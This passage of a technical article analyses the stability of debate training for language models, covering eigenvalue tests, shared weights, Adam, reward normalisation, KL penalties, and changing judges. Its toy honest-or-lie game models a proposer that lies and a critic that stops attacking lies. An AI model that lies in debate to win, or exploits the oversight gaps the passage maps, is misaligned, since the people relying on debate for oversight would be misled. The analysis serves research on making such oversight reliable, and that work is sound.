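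Rounding matters because training steps are small. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring numbers in the 16-bit format bfloat16 are about 0.00012 apart. The optimiser Adam, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, moves each weight by about 10⁻⁶ per step. If the program stored only the rounded weight, a step that small would leave it unchanged. Programs often keep a more precise copy of the weights for the updates, but the model that writes the debates may still use rounded ones. A rounded weight would then change only after around 60 steps in the same direction. Nikolaou and colleagues say that their theorem does not cover choices such as this kind of rounding and non-smooth activation functions. A non-smooth activation is a smaller problem, since V stays continuous and only its derivatives jump.

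One can still define a test in these cases by replacing V with its average over small random Gaussian shifts of the weights. This average is smooth no matter how many jumps V has. But its derivatives describe motion only over distances larger than the shifts, and an engineer would have to check that the run follows them at that scale.

### When one model plays both roles

The test in its basic form assumes two sets of weights. Kenton and colleagues used one, and so did Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, who trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. With shared weights θ, x and y both equal θ, and the training update is the sum of the two roles' policy gradients:

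$$G(\theta)=V_x(\theta,\theta)-V_y(\theta,\theta).$$

Each role's samples push the weights towards a higher reward for that role, with the other role's play held fixed. The resulting update differs from the gradient of V(θ, θ), which would have a plus sign.

Training rests wherever G is zero, which requires only that the two gradients cancel. Take V = x − x²/2 + y + y²/2 with one weight per player. Separate players would settle at x = 1 and y = −1. A shared weight moves at the rate

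$$G(\theta)=(1-\theta)-(1+\theta)=-2\theta,$$

so it settles at 0, halfway between what is best for the proposer and what is best for the critic. The point is stable, yet either role could win more often if it could move alone. The weight might control, for instance, how confidently the model asserts things, with the proposer profiting from more confidence and the critic from less.

Such compromises may be common. Setting G to zero gives one equation per weight, but setting both gradients to zero gives two, and a system with twice as many equations as unknowns usually has no solution. Language models may avoid this problem because the two roles have different prompts and a large model may have enough spare capacity to learn them almost separately. Kenton and colleagues say their two roles may have interfered with each other, and note that separate weights would double the memory needed. An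 engineer can check for a compromise by computing the two roles' gradients separately. If both are large while their sum is near zero, the run has reached one.

The location of a compromise depends on how much each role contributes to the batch. If the proposer's gradient counts twice as much as the critic's, the weight in the example settles at 1/3. This ratio occurs in the three-turn debates of Kenton and colleagues, where two of the three turns that the program can pick for training belong to the proposer.

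To find the Jacobian for shared weights, differentiate G. Changing θ moves both arguments of V at once, so V_x contributes V_xx + V_xy and V_y contributes V_yx + V_yy:

$$K=V_{xx}+V_{xy}-V_{yx}-V_{yy}.$$

V_yx is the transpose of V_xy, so V_xy − V_yx is antisymmetric and the symmetric part of K is V_xx − V_yy. This difference is negative definite at a strict local Nash equilibrium, so every eigenvalue of K has a negative real part, as it does when the debaters have separate weights. A strict Nash point that a shared model can reach is therefore locally stable under continuous learning.

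Shared weights can also hide instability. In the game V = xy, separate players circle the origin, but a single shared weight never moves because G = θ − θ = 0 everywhere. Cycling can return with several shared weights. If V = xᵀAy for an antisymmetric matrix A, then G = 2Aθ, which rotates θ. And because only the difference V_xx − V_yy has to be negative definite, strong curvature in one role can offset the wrong curvature in the other. Stability under K therefore does not show that the two roles would be stable as separate models.

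### The update that the program actually applies

J describes players that follow the plain gradient of V. Few training programs do this, and a different update rule can reverse the verdict on the same game. Foerster and colleagues' opponent-learning awareness is a clear example. Each player anticipates the other's next gradient step, of size η, and adds a correction for its own influence on that step. For V = xy, the corrections are −ηx and −ηy, so the Jacobian becomes

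$$\begin{pmatrix}-\eta & 1\\ -1 & -\eta\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues change from ±i to −η ± i, so the circling becomes an inward spiral. Foerster and colleagues found that such learners converged to the Nash equilibrium in repeated matching pennies, another zero-sum game. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) consider the method impractical for language models because the computing resources it needs grow with the square of the number of weights.

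In general, a training step is best treated as a map from the program's whole state, including the weights and any values the optimiser stores, to its next state. A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue of the map's derivative there has magnitude below 1. For plain simultaneous steps of size h, this derivative is I + hJ, but most training programs use Adam, which has a different derivative.

Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If P is the diagonal matrix of these scaling factors, J becomes PJ, and every weight in effect has its own learning rate. A strict local Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game stays stable under continuous learning for any fixed P, because zᵀP⁻¹z changes at the rate 2zᵀJz, which is negative for every nonzero displacement z. Other stable points may become unstable. For example, the rest point of V = x²/2 + 2xy +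 3y²/2, the game from the discussion of Stackelberg equilibria, is stable only if y learns more than a third as fast as x. The average gradient is zero at a rest point, so Adam's scaling there depends only on sampling noise. If the critic's sampled gradients were more than three times as noisy as the proposer's, Adam would slow the critic enough to make this point unstable, even if both had the same nominal learning rate.

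The calculation therefore has to include the noise level. With exact gradients, Adam's estimate of gradient size would shrink to zero at a rest point, leaving it to divide by only a small safety constant, typically 10⁻⁸. At Liu and colleagues' learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the effective step for tiny displacements would then be 100, far too large for the continuous-learning approximation to be meaningful.

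Adam also has a memory. Each step follows a running average of past gradients, in which the old average commonly has weight β = 0.9 and the newest gradient 0.1. Leaving the rescaling aside, the displacement along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ changes by factors μ that solve

$$\mu^2-\big(1+\beta+h(1-\beta)\lambda\big)\mu+\beta=0.$$

Adding memory to the damped game with λ = −0.1 ± i cuts the largest stable step about nineteenfold, from 0.198 to about 0.0105. The averaged gradient lags behind the rotation, so each step lands further outside the spiral. For a real negative eigenvalue, the same memory raises the limit nineteenfold. A step size based on experience training a single model, where rotation does not arise, can therefore be much too large for two opponents.

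The reward is usually processed before it reaches the optimiser. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward for the role, leaves the expected gradient unchanged because a constant times the score function averages to zero. F and J therefore stay the same, but the training run may still change. Liu and colleagues kept a separate baseline for each role and game. When they trained without these baselines, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their average score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With the baselines, the score rose from 40% to 47%. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to gradient variance, which a test of the noise-free game cannot detect.

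Group-normalised advantages change the objective a player maximises. For each question, the program samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. (Piche and colleagues subtract only the mean of the other samples, which does not change the expected gradient.) If a verdict is simply a win or a loss and the proposer wins with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). For large groups, dividing by it means the proposer maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p, because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Questions that one side nearly always wins then count for more, which moves the rest points.

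This normalisation can also stop the game from being zero-sum. That happens if each group at the critic's turn contains critiques of one answer, as in Kenton and colleagues' sampling scheme, while each group at the proposer's turn contains different answers to one question. The critic then minimises 2 arcsin √p averaged over individual answers, but the proposer maximises the same function of its average win rate on the question. Because the function is curved, these two objectives are not exact opposites. The mixed derivatives no longer cancel, so the stability theorem for strict Nash equilibria does not apply automatically. Kenton and colleagues do not say whether their algorithm normalises in this way.

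A length penalty on the critique also weakens the cancellation, because it depends on both players' weights, as some answers lead to longer critiques than others. A penalty on the proposer's first answer depends only on the proposer's weights and leaves the cancellation intact. If P(x, y) is now the critic's expected penalty, the symmetric part of J gains the off-diagonal block −P_xy/2. A strict local Nash equilibrium remains stable as long as the norm of P_xy is less than twice the smallest of the players' own curvatures. This should hold when nearly all critiques stay within the limit, since the penalty is then close to zero. The same condition applies to a KL penalty on the critic.

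Dividing each response's update by its length, with the baseline b held fixed, makes each debater in effect maximise (r − b) divided by the length of its own response. This favours short wins and long losses. Because the two responses can differ in length, the debaters' objectives are no longer opposites. Liu and colleagues leave out this division to avoid length bias.

Clipping in PPO probably matters least for local stability. PPO stops reinforcing a response once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%, since the batch was sampled. At the start of each batch no probability has changed, so the first step follows the same gradient as it would without clipping. If no response reaches the limit near the rest point, clipping leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Further away, it can keep an unstable run within bounds, so that it circles instead of diverging. PPO also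 trains a value function to predict rewards. If the advantages use its predictions in place of observed rewards, errors in those predictions alter the update, and the value function's weights belong in the state.

### What to write down before applying the test

The eigenvalues refer to a definite system only once an engineer has specified all of the following:

1. Players. List everything that learns during the run, including a learned judge or a value function. A pool of old opponents counts too, because it makes the update depend on past weights. Piche and colleagues, for example, draw the opponent from a pool of earlier versions with a set probability.
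2. Weights. State whether the roles share them, which of them train, and at what precision the model samples. Piche and colleagues train only adapters, small matrices added to a fixed model, so their game has far fewer dimensions than the full network.
3. Payoff. Write out each role's complete reward, with format, length and KL penalties, along with the length limits and the sampling rule. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, a badly formatted reasoning trace replaces the player's whole reward with −1, and the opponent does not receive the difference.
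4. Update rule. Give the optimiser and its memory, the learning rates, any clipping or normalisation of rewards, and the share of each batch that trains each role.
5. Prompt distribution. Fix how often each question comes up. A curriculum that moves on to harder questions changes D(q), and with it V.

Liu and colleagues published their code, so an outsider could fill in most of this list for their games. Nobody outside Google DeepMind could complete the last two items for the debate runs of Kenton and colleagues, because the set of problems and the algorithm are proprietary.

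## Finding a rest point at which to apply the test

Even with the whole list filled in, the test needs a rest point where no eigenvalue of J has a real part of zero. In most smooth games, this would not be a problem. *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria in 'Almost All'* (2020) confirms that in zero-sum games local Nash equilibria are almost always strict, and hence locally stable. Such equilibria are also isolated, so no other rest point lies right beside them. Where there is an exception, a tiny change to the payoffs can remove it. For example, *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2014) describes a game with a continuum of equilibria, in which breaking the symmetry even slightly removes all but one.

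But in a two-turn debate, the payoff V is linear in each debater's output probabilities and depends on the weights only through those probabilities. Both facts hold whatever the judge's verdicts are, so a small change in the judge can't remove the degeneracies they cause.

### Mixed equilibria make the debaters circle

Suppose the proposer either answers honestly or lies, and the critic either attacks the answer or concedes that it is right. The proposer's win rates are:

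| | Critic attacks | Critic concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer is honest | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Proposer lies | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose an attack usually exposes a lie but backfires against an honest answer, and the critic can't tell which it is facing. Then no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the critic always concedes, the proposer does better to lie. If the proposer always lies, the critic does better to attack. The proposer then does better to be honest, and the critic does better to concede again.

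The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that both players randomise. Let p be the probability that the proposer is honest and a the probability that the critic attacks. The payoff is

$$V = 0.8 - 0.1p - 0.6a + 0.8pa.$$

The proposer is indifferent between its options when 0.8a = 0.1, and the critic when 0.8p = 0.6. So the proposer is honest 75% of the time, the critic attacks 12.5% of the time, and the proposer wins 72.5% of the debates.

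With two options, only the difference between the two scores that enter the softmax (the logits) matters, so give each player one weight and write p = 1/(1 + e^{−u}) and a = 1/(1 + e^{−w}). The proposer's gradient is then

$$V_u = p(1-p)(0.8a - 0.1).$$

At the equilibrium the bracket is zero whatever u is, so V_uu = 0. In the same way V_ww = 0. The mixed derivative is 0.8 · p(1 − p) · a(1 − a), or about 0.0164, and therefore

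$$J \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.0164 \\ -0.0164 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda \approx \pm 0.0164i.$$

The eigenvalue test is inconclusive in this case, but the question can be settled another way. In *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021) study games in which each player's weights pass through a smooth function before entering a simpler game. They construct a quantity that never increases during continuous-time learning. When the simpler game is linear in each player's output, as it is here, the quantity stays constant. The debaters therefore follow a closed loop around the equilibrium without converging to it.

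One full cycle near the equilibrium takes about 383 units of learning time. When the proposer is honest more than 75% of the time, attacks are no longer worthwhile and the critic makes fewer of them. Once the attack rate falls below 12.5%, lying becomes worthwhile, and the proposer grows less honest until attacks are worthwhile again. This is close to the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, except that here the critic becomes less inclined to attack, not less skilled at it. If both players update simultaneously with step size 1, the cycle also widens, and its distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 5,150 steps.

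This result does not depend on the four win rates chosen here. Because V is linear in each player's probabilities, the diagonal blocks of J are zero at any fully mixed equilibrium, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. So and Ma (2025) point out in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* that if one eigenvalue has a negative real part, another must have a positive real part. At best, all the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, which is always the case in zero-sum games because J is antisymmetric.

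A different learning rule does not help if it only rescales each player's gradient. So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if the eigenvalues stay imaginary under every such positive definite rescaling, and mixed equilibria of zero-sum games meet this condition. For instance, exponential weights, which adds each option's payoff directly to its logit, gives eigenvalues of about ±0.115i here, so the debaters cycle seven times as fast but still don't converge.

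### Pure equilibria lie at infinity

The game has a mixed equilibrium only because the critic couldn't recognise a lie. In an actual debate, the critic reads the answer before responding. If it could recognise lies, it would attack them and concede to honest answers. The proposer would then win 70% of the time with honest answers and 20% with lies, so it would always be honest. More generally, in a two-turn debate where the critic sees everything that affects the verdict, one can find a pure equilibrium by working backwards, choosing the best critique for each answer and then the best answer given those critiques. Mixed equilibria arise when the critic lacks information or can't respond differently to answers that deserve different responses.

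Pure equilibria have a different problem. Hold the critic at its best replies, so that V = 0.2 + 0.5p. The proposer's gradient is

$$V_u = 0.5\,p(1-p),$$

which is positive at every finite u. A softmax never gives an option a probability of exactly one, so the proposer can always gain a little by raising u further. The equilibrium is at u = ∞, and no setting of the weights is a rest point.

Applying the test at a point far along the way to a pure equilibrium doesn't help, because the derivatives there shrink toward zero. The second derivative is 0.5 p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is about −0.0049 when the proposer is honest 99% of the time and −0.0005 at 99.9%. Each tenfold drop in the chance of dishonesty shrinks it roughly tenfold. The mixed derivatives shrink faster. If the critic also avoids attacking honest answers 99% of the time, the mixed derivative between that habit and the proposer's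 honesty is about 0.00002. In the limit J is zero and the test is inconclusive. Near a pure equilibrium, the debaters slow down rather than circle. Starting from an even chance of honesty, the proposer needs 216 units of learning time to reach 99% and 2,026 to reach 99.9%.

A small gradient is poor evidence that a run is near a rest point, because the gradient is also small wherever the policy is nearly certain.

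Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove a general bound of this kind. (GRPO is a widely used training algorithm that normalises rewards by group.) For one question, let π* be the probability that the model gives the correct answer, and X the largest norm among the matrices of features from which the model computes its logits. Then the second-derivative matrix H of the expected reward satisfies

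$$\lVert H \rVert \le 4X^2\,\pi^*(1-\pi^*).$$

The factor π*(1 − π*) is the variance of a reward that is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other. The lemma assumes a single learner, logits that are linear in the weights, and exactly one correct answer per question, so it doesn't cover a debate as it stands. The toy game behaves the same way if we use the variance in expected reward between the responses that the model might give, which is the variance that has to shrink. The judge's verdict still varies from debate to debate even when the proposer is certain to be honest, and that variance does not shrink.

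### Which equilibria can learners reach?

Pure equilibria can be stable when play is described in terms of probabilities. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, analyse learners that keep a running score for each option and turn the scores into probabilities, with some smoothing. Exponential weights is the standard example. They show that a pair of fixed choices is stable and attracting if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, which in this setting means that each player's choice is the only best reply to the other's. With noisy feedback, the result holds with a probability as close to one as desired.

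Boone and Mertikopoulos also prove that such learners can approach a strict equilibrium at a geometric rate. In the example, exponential weights takes 9.2 units of learning time to raise the probability of honesty from 50% to 99%, and 13.8 to raise it to 99.9%. The policy gradient is much slower because it multiplies each update by p(1 − p), so their rates can't be assumed to hold for debate training.

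Their main theorem also covers sets of strategies. A set containing some of each player's pure strategies and all the mixtures of them is stable and attracting exactly when it is closed under better replies, meaning that any deviation out of it lowers the deviating player's payoff. In the game where the critic can't recognise lies, every pure strategy is a better reply to something, and the only closed set is the whole game, so the theorem doesn't predict where the debaters will go.

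More surprisingly, the same holds for the critic that *can* recognise lies. Its honest equilibrium is not strict, because attacking lies and always conceding are both best replies to a proposer that never lies. But if the critic always concedes, the proposer gains by lying, and once it lies, the critic's other options matter again. By the theorem, the honest equilibrium, as a single point, does not attract these learners.

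If the critic attacks a lie with probability b, a lying proposer wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6b. An honest proposer wins with probability 0.7, so lying wins more often only when b is below 1/6. Every critic with a higher b deters lies and forms an equilibrium with the honest proposer. The payoff favors no particular value of b among these equilibria, so J has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. Updates made for other reasons could move b from 90% to 20% without changing the win rate, and the first sign of trouble would come only after b had fallen below 1/6.

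### Many settings of the weights give the same policy

V is flat in the direction of the critic's readiness to attack lies, although the critic's behaviour changes along it. Neural networks also have flat directions that leave their behaviour unchanged. The smallest example is a softmax with two logits, since adding the same number to both leaves the probabilities the same. A transformer has many more. In each attention head, for example, the value and output matrices act one after the other, so multiplying the first by any invertible matrix and the second by that matrix's inverse leaves the model's output unchanged. If the head has dimension 128, this alone gives 128², or 16,384, flat directions per head.

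To see what these do to the test, let φ = f(x) and ψ = g(y) be coordinates for the two debaters' policies, such as their logits, and let W(φ, ψ) be the payoff in terms of those coordinates. Then V(x, y) = W(f(x), g(y)). Differentiating twice in the proposer's weights gives

$$V_{xx} = f'^{\top} W_{\varphi\varphi} f' + \sum_k \frac{\partial W}{\partial \varphi_k}\,\nabla^2 f_k,$$

where f′ is the matrix of first derivatives of f. At an equilibrium of the policy game that the model can represent, the derivatives ∂W/∂φ_k are all zero and the sum drops out. The same goes for the critic. Writing M for the matrix with blocks f′ and g′ on its diagonal, we get

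$$J_{\text{weights}} = M^{\top} J_{\text{policy}}\, M.$$

If the model can't represent the equilibrium, training may still come to rest at a point where no available change to the weights improves the result. The sum then remains and can add positive or negative curvature.

If moving the weights in a direction v leaves both policies unchanged, then Mv = 0 and M has an eigenvalue of zero. This rules out strict return, because weights nudged along v are also at a rest point, and training leaves them there. Flokas and colleagues make the same observation for games with hidden structure, where one solution corresponds to many settings of the weights, so no single setting can attract all the others.

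Most of what an engineer cares about survives, however. Suppose J_policy has a negative definite symmetric part, as it does at a strict equilibrium of a zero-sum policy game. For an eigenvector v of J_weights with length 1,

$$\lambda = (Mv)^{*}\, J_{\text{policy}}\,(Mv).$$

So either Mv = 0 and λ is zero, or the real part of λ is negative. No disturbance grows to first order. Repeated zero eigenvalues can sometimes produce slow linear growth, but they cannot here, because that would require a displacement w that J_weights maps to a nonzero flat direction v, and then |v|² = (Mv)ᵀ J_policy Mw = 0, which is a contradiction.

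If M also keeps the same rank nearby, the weights that give the equilibrium policy form a smooth surface. After a small disturbance, training returns to this surface, usually at a different point, and the debaters behave as they did before. For a safety argument, this should be just as good as returning to the original weights. Sampling noise is not much of a threat either, because the score functions have no component along directions that leave the policy unchanged, so plain gradient steps do not move the weights along them. Adam can move the weights in those directions because it rescales each weight separately, but the debaters would still produce the same arguments.

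Flokas and colleagues call this weaker property hidden stability, meaning that if the players' outputs start near the solution, they stay near it. They also prove that the outputs converge if the simpler game is strictly convex or strictly concave in at least one player's output and the starting weights can reach the solution. Their proofs give every output its own separate weights. This is far from true of a language model, where training on one question changes the answers to others. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) comes closer to real networks. It shows that alternating gradient steps reach a Nash equilibrium in a broad class of games between two-layer networks, given suitable initialisation and enough width. There seems to be no comparable result for transformers.

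### How a KL penalty creates a stable rest point

A KL penalty introduces the curvature that V lacks. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) writes down the payoff for two language models that compete for a preference verdict, and the same form works for debate:

$$V_\beta = V - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_x \,\Vert\, \rho_x) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_y \,\Vert\, \rho_y).$$

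Here ρ_x and ρ_y are the reference policies and β is the weight of the penalty. The game is still zero-sum.

In the honest-or-lie game, suppose that both references happen to sit at the equilibrium, 75% honest and 12.5% attack. Near its reference, the proposer's KL term is approximately ½ p(1 − p)(u − u_ref)², so the penalty adds −βp(1 − p) to the diagonal of J. The critic's adds −βa(1 − a). With β = 0.05,

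$$J \approx \begin{pmatrix} -0.0094 & 0.0164 \\ -0.0164 & -0.0055 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda \approx -0.0074 \pm 0.0163i.$$

The equilibrium has not moved, but the debaters now spiral into it. Their distance from it halves about every 93 units of learning time, or every quarter of a turn. Simultaneous steps are stable at any size up to about 46.

This works for any pair of references, as long as neither rules out an option. At any rest point of the penalised game, the proposer's own curvature is −βp(1 − p) and the critic's is −βa(1 − a). Both are negative, so the point is a strict local Nash equilibrium, which is stable in a zero-sum game. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) goes beyond local stability. It fixes an estimated payoff, much as a frozen judge does, and shows that KL-regularised self-play converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. This guarantee covers the final policies, not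 just their average over time. But the players update their policies directly rather than through a network.

The penalty also moves the rest point for a pure equilibrium from infinite to finite log-odds. In the example where honesty wins 70% of the time and lying wins 20%, the penalised proposer stops when its log-odds of honesty exceed the reference's by 0.5/β. The table shows the resulting rest points for a proposer whose reference is honest half the time.

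| Penalty weight β | Honesty at the rest point | Eigenvalue | Time to halve a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.995% | −0.0000023 | 305,000 |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | −0.00066 | 1,040 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | −0.098 | 7 |

With a light penalty, the proposer is almost always honest, but a run might well end before the proposer recovers from a single disturbance. With a heavy penalty, it recovers quickly, but to a point where it lies more than a quarter of the time. So a negative real part is of little use unless we also know how negative it is and how long the run will last.

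The penalty also does little to protect the critic's readiness to attack lies. A program normally computes the critic's KL term on the answers the proposer actually gives. If one answer in 22,000 is a lie, as in the first row, the critic's response to lies hardly affects the penalty. By the same calculation as before, the eigenvalue in that direction is on the order of −10⁻¹¹. To preserve this skill, the engineer would have to compute the penalty on debates that contain lies.

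A KL penalty depends only on the policy, so it cannot remove flat directions, in which the weights change but the policy does not. Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, removes some of them. But rotations of an attention head's value and output matrices change neither the output nor the size of the weights, so 8,128 of the 16,384 flat directions in each head remain. These do no harm, so it is simpler to test only whether the policy returns to its rest point.

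### The rest point now depends on the reference

In the repaired game, the references were set at the equilibrium, but nobody knows the equilibrium of a real debate in advance. In practice, the reference is usually the model from before the run. If both references instead choose each option half the time, and β = 0.05, the debaters in the honest-or-lie game settle where the proposer is honest 82.8% of the time and the critic attacks 22.3% of the time. Settling there is fairly harmless, since either player could gain only about 1.4 percentage points by switching to its best reply.

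If the reference critic attacks only 1% of the time, honesty at the rest point falls to 57.4%, even though the judge and the win rates are unchanged. The trained critic attacks in 14.4% of debates there. Always attacking would cut the proposer's win rate by 12 points, but the penalty for departing so far from the reference outweighs the gain. The eigenvalue test would correctly classify this rest point as locally stable. But the point is an equilibrium of V_β, not of V, and it depends on the reference critic as much as on debate.

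*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) measured this effect in small games with known solutions. In one of them, a three-card game called Kuhn poker, Leal held the reference policy fixed away from the equilibria and varied the weight of the penalty. Lowering the weight from 2.0 to 0.35 brought the players closer to equilibrium. Their exploitability, the sum of what the two could gain by switching to their best replies, fell from 0.25 to 0.085. At a weight of 0.25, however, the run became unstable and exploitability rose to 0.195.

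So and Ma's convergence theorem describes a similar trade-off. The players repeatedly move part of the way towards a smoothed best reply, which, with the usual entropy smoothing, is the best reply under a KL penalty with a uniform reference. If the game has a unique Nash equilibrium and the eigenvalues stay imaginary in a neighbourhood of it, as they do in the honest-or-lie game, the players converge to a point near the equilibrium. Reducing the smoothing β brings this point as close to the equilibrium as we like, but the theorem then requires smaller steps, roughly in proportion to β². For the honest-or-lie game with β = 0.05, it requires each player to move less than 27% of the way to its smoothed best reply each round. With β = 0.01, the rest point is much closer to the Nash equilibrium, at 77.3% honesty and 14% attacks, but the limit drops to about 1.5%.

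They also prove that, conversely, if a mixed equilibrium isn't uniformly stable, some choice of smoothing makes the nearby rest point unstable once β is small enough, no matter how small the steps are. This can't happen in zero-sum debates, but it may happen in a debate whose rewards are not quite opposed.

The two standard ways to remove the bias are to reduce the weight of the penalty over time and to let the reference slowly follow the current policy. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) states that both lead back to a Nash equilibrium, citing convergence proofs for learners that adjust their probabilities directly. Reducing β also removes the damping. In the example, the real part of the eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to β, so at the end of the schedule the test gives the same result as it would without the penalty.

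A moving reference works better at a mixed equilibrium. It becomes part of the system's state and adds rows to the matrix. In the honest-or-lie game with β = 0.05, a reference that approaches the policy at a slow rate ε adds two eigenvalues of about (−0.84 ± 0.37i)ε. Their real parts are negative, so the debaters settle at 75% honesty and 12.5% attacks, with no bias. But at a pure equilibrium, the reference moves towards infinity along with the policy, so the rest point disappears again.

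When there are many equilibria, the initial reference still influences which one the run reaches. Leal started the reference at a chosen equilibrium and let it follow the policy. In five small games, the players ended up on average within 0.007 of the chosen point, on a scale from 0 to at most 1. He also found that a run can look settled without being where the theory predicts. When the step was too large, runs of one game always reached low exploitability but ended at quite different equilibria depending on the random seed. A smaller step removed the scatter. An engineer who finds what looks like a rest point could therefore repeat the run with several seeds before testing it.

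All of this assumes that the run has a KL penalty. Ge and colleagues omit the penalty from their analysis of training on answers that a program can check, citing recent work in which dropping it led to faster convergence and better results. If debate training also drops the penalty, the debaters may never come near a rest point to which the test applies.

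## Allowing for a judge that changes during training

With a frozen judge, the debaters play one fixed game. But they may eventually learn all they can from that judge, which is a good reason to let it change. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a small language model to write hard tasks and another to answer them, while a separate judge model scored the answers. With a frozen judge, benchmark scores levelled off after about three rounds. With a judge retrained every round, scores rose through all ten rounds, and the final average was 37.6, compared with 34.5 for the frozen judge.

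What happens to the eigenvalue test depends on how the judge changes:

- A frozen judge gives a single game, and the test applies as it stands.
- A judge that the engineer retrains now and then gives a sequence of games, each with its own rest points and its own J.
- A judge that trains continuously on the debaters' output is a third player, so J gains a row and a column of blocks.
- A judge may also drift for outside reasons, such as new instructions to human raters. The payoff then depends on time, in a way the debaters do not influence.

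### How far a rest point moves

Let z stand for both debaters' weights and s for a number that describes the judge. The game gradient is then F(z, s), and the rest point z*(s) satisfies F(z*(s), s) = 0. Differentiating this equation in s gives J dz*/ds + ∂F/∂s = 0. For a small change of judge, therefore,

$$\Delta z^{*} \approx -J^{-1}\,\Delta F,$$

where ΔF is the game gradient that the new judge produces at the old rest point. An engineer can estimate ΔF without any further training, by scoring debates between the current models with the new judge.

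In the honest-or-lie game, suppose that a new judge is more gullible, so that a lie wins 90% of the time instead of 80% when the critic concedes. Using the probabilities p (honesty) and a (attack) as coordinates,

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.8\\-0.8&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta F=\begin{pmatrix}-0.0875\\0.025\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta z^{*}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.031\\0.109\end{pmatrix}.$$

The formula predicts that honesty rises from 75% to 78.1% and attacks from 12.5% to 23.4%. At the exact new equilibrium, honesty is 77.8% and attacks are 22.2%. A more gullible judge leads to more honesty because the critic now loses more by conceding to a lie, so lies have to be rarer before the critic is willing to concede.

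The formula gives the new equilibrium, but the debaters may not reach it. Without a KL penalty, debaters at the old equilibrium would start to circle the new one, with the attack rate swinging between about 12% and 39%.

J⁻¹ divides each component of ΔF by the corresponding eigenvalue, so a small change in the judge causes a large shift along a nearly flat direction. Suppose a proposer can phrase the same answer in two styles that the judge scores equally, and a KL penalty of weight β pulls the proposer towards a reference policy that uses each style half the time. The curvature in the direction that changes the mix of styles is only −β/4. If a retrained judge favours one style by 5 percentage points, ΔF in that direction is 0.05/4, and the log-odds of the favoured style rise by 0.05/β. Its share rises from 50% to 73% if β = 0.05, and to 99.995% if β = 0.005.

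With no penalty, J has a zero eigenvalue and the formula does not apply. Every mixture of the two styles was a rest point under the old judge, but under the new one the proposer keeps moving towards using a single style and never comes to rest. Directions that leave both policies unchanged are still harmless.

### A judge that the engineer retrains now and then

Testing each game separately is informative only if the debaters nearly settle between retrainings of the judge. In each round, Chu and colleagues trained the task writer for 5 steps, the solver for 15 and the judge for 8. Scores were still rising in the tenth round, so the models had probably not settled in any of the games.

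If the debaters don't settle, the stability test has to cover a whole cycle of judges. Training under each judge multiplies a small displacement from the rest point by that judge's matrix, and the product of these matrices over a cycle determines whether the displacement shrinks. Feng, Fu and colleagues (2023) state in *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* that, for linear systems that repeat with a fixed period, the rest point is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of this product has magnitude below 1.

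The product can fail this test even when every judge passes the ordinary one. Suppose one judge gives the payoff V = x²/2 + 2xy + 3y²/2 and another gives V = −3x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2. In both games the origin is stable and both eigenvalues of J are −1. If training alternates between the judges, with one unit of learning time for each, the product has an eigenvalue of about −1.9, so some displacements nearly double with every cycle. The origin is unstable for any interval between about 0.59 and 2.1 units. With shorter intervals the two games average out to a stable one, and with longer intervals the debaters have time to move back toward the origin under each judge.

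The origin is not a Nash equilibrium in either game. If all the judges share a strict local Nash equilibrium, switching between them cannot destabilise it under continuous learning, because the debaters move closer to it under every judge. If each retraining moves the rest point by at most Δ, and the debaters approach it at an exponential rate of at least μ for a time T between retrainings, their distance from it settles below Δ/(1 − e^{−μT}). This bound is local, so Δ must also be small enough to keep the debaters near the rest point.

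### A judge that drifts for outside reasons

Drift in the judge acts like a long series of small retrainings. If it moves a strict local Nash equilibrium at speed v, debaters near the equilibrium stay within about v/μ of it. Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018) prove a global result of this kind for strongly monotone games in *Learning in Time-Varying Games*. For zero-sum games, strong monotonicity means that the symmetric part of J is negative definite by a fixed margin everywhere, a much stronger condition than one can assume for a language model.

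In a nearly flat direction, a given drift of the judge moves the rest point faster, and the debaters follow that point more slowly. In the example with two styles, cutting the penalty to a tenth makes the lag about a hundred times as large.

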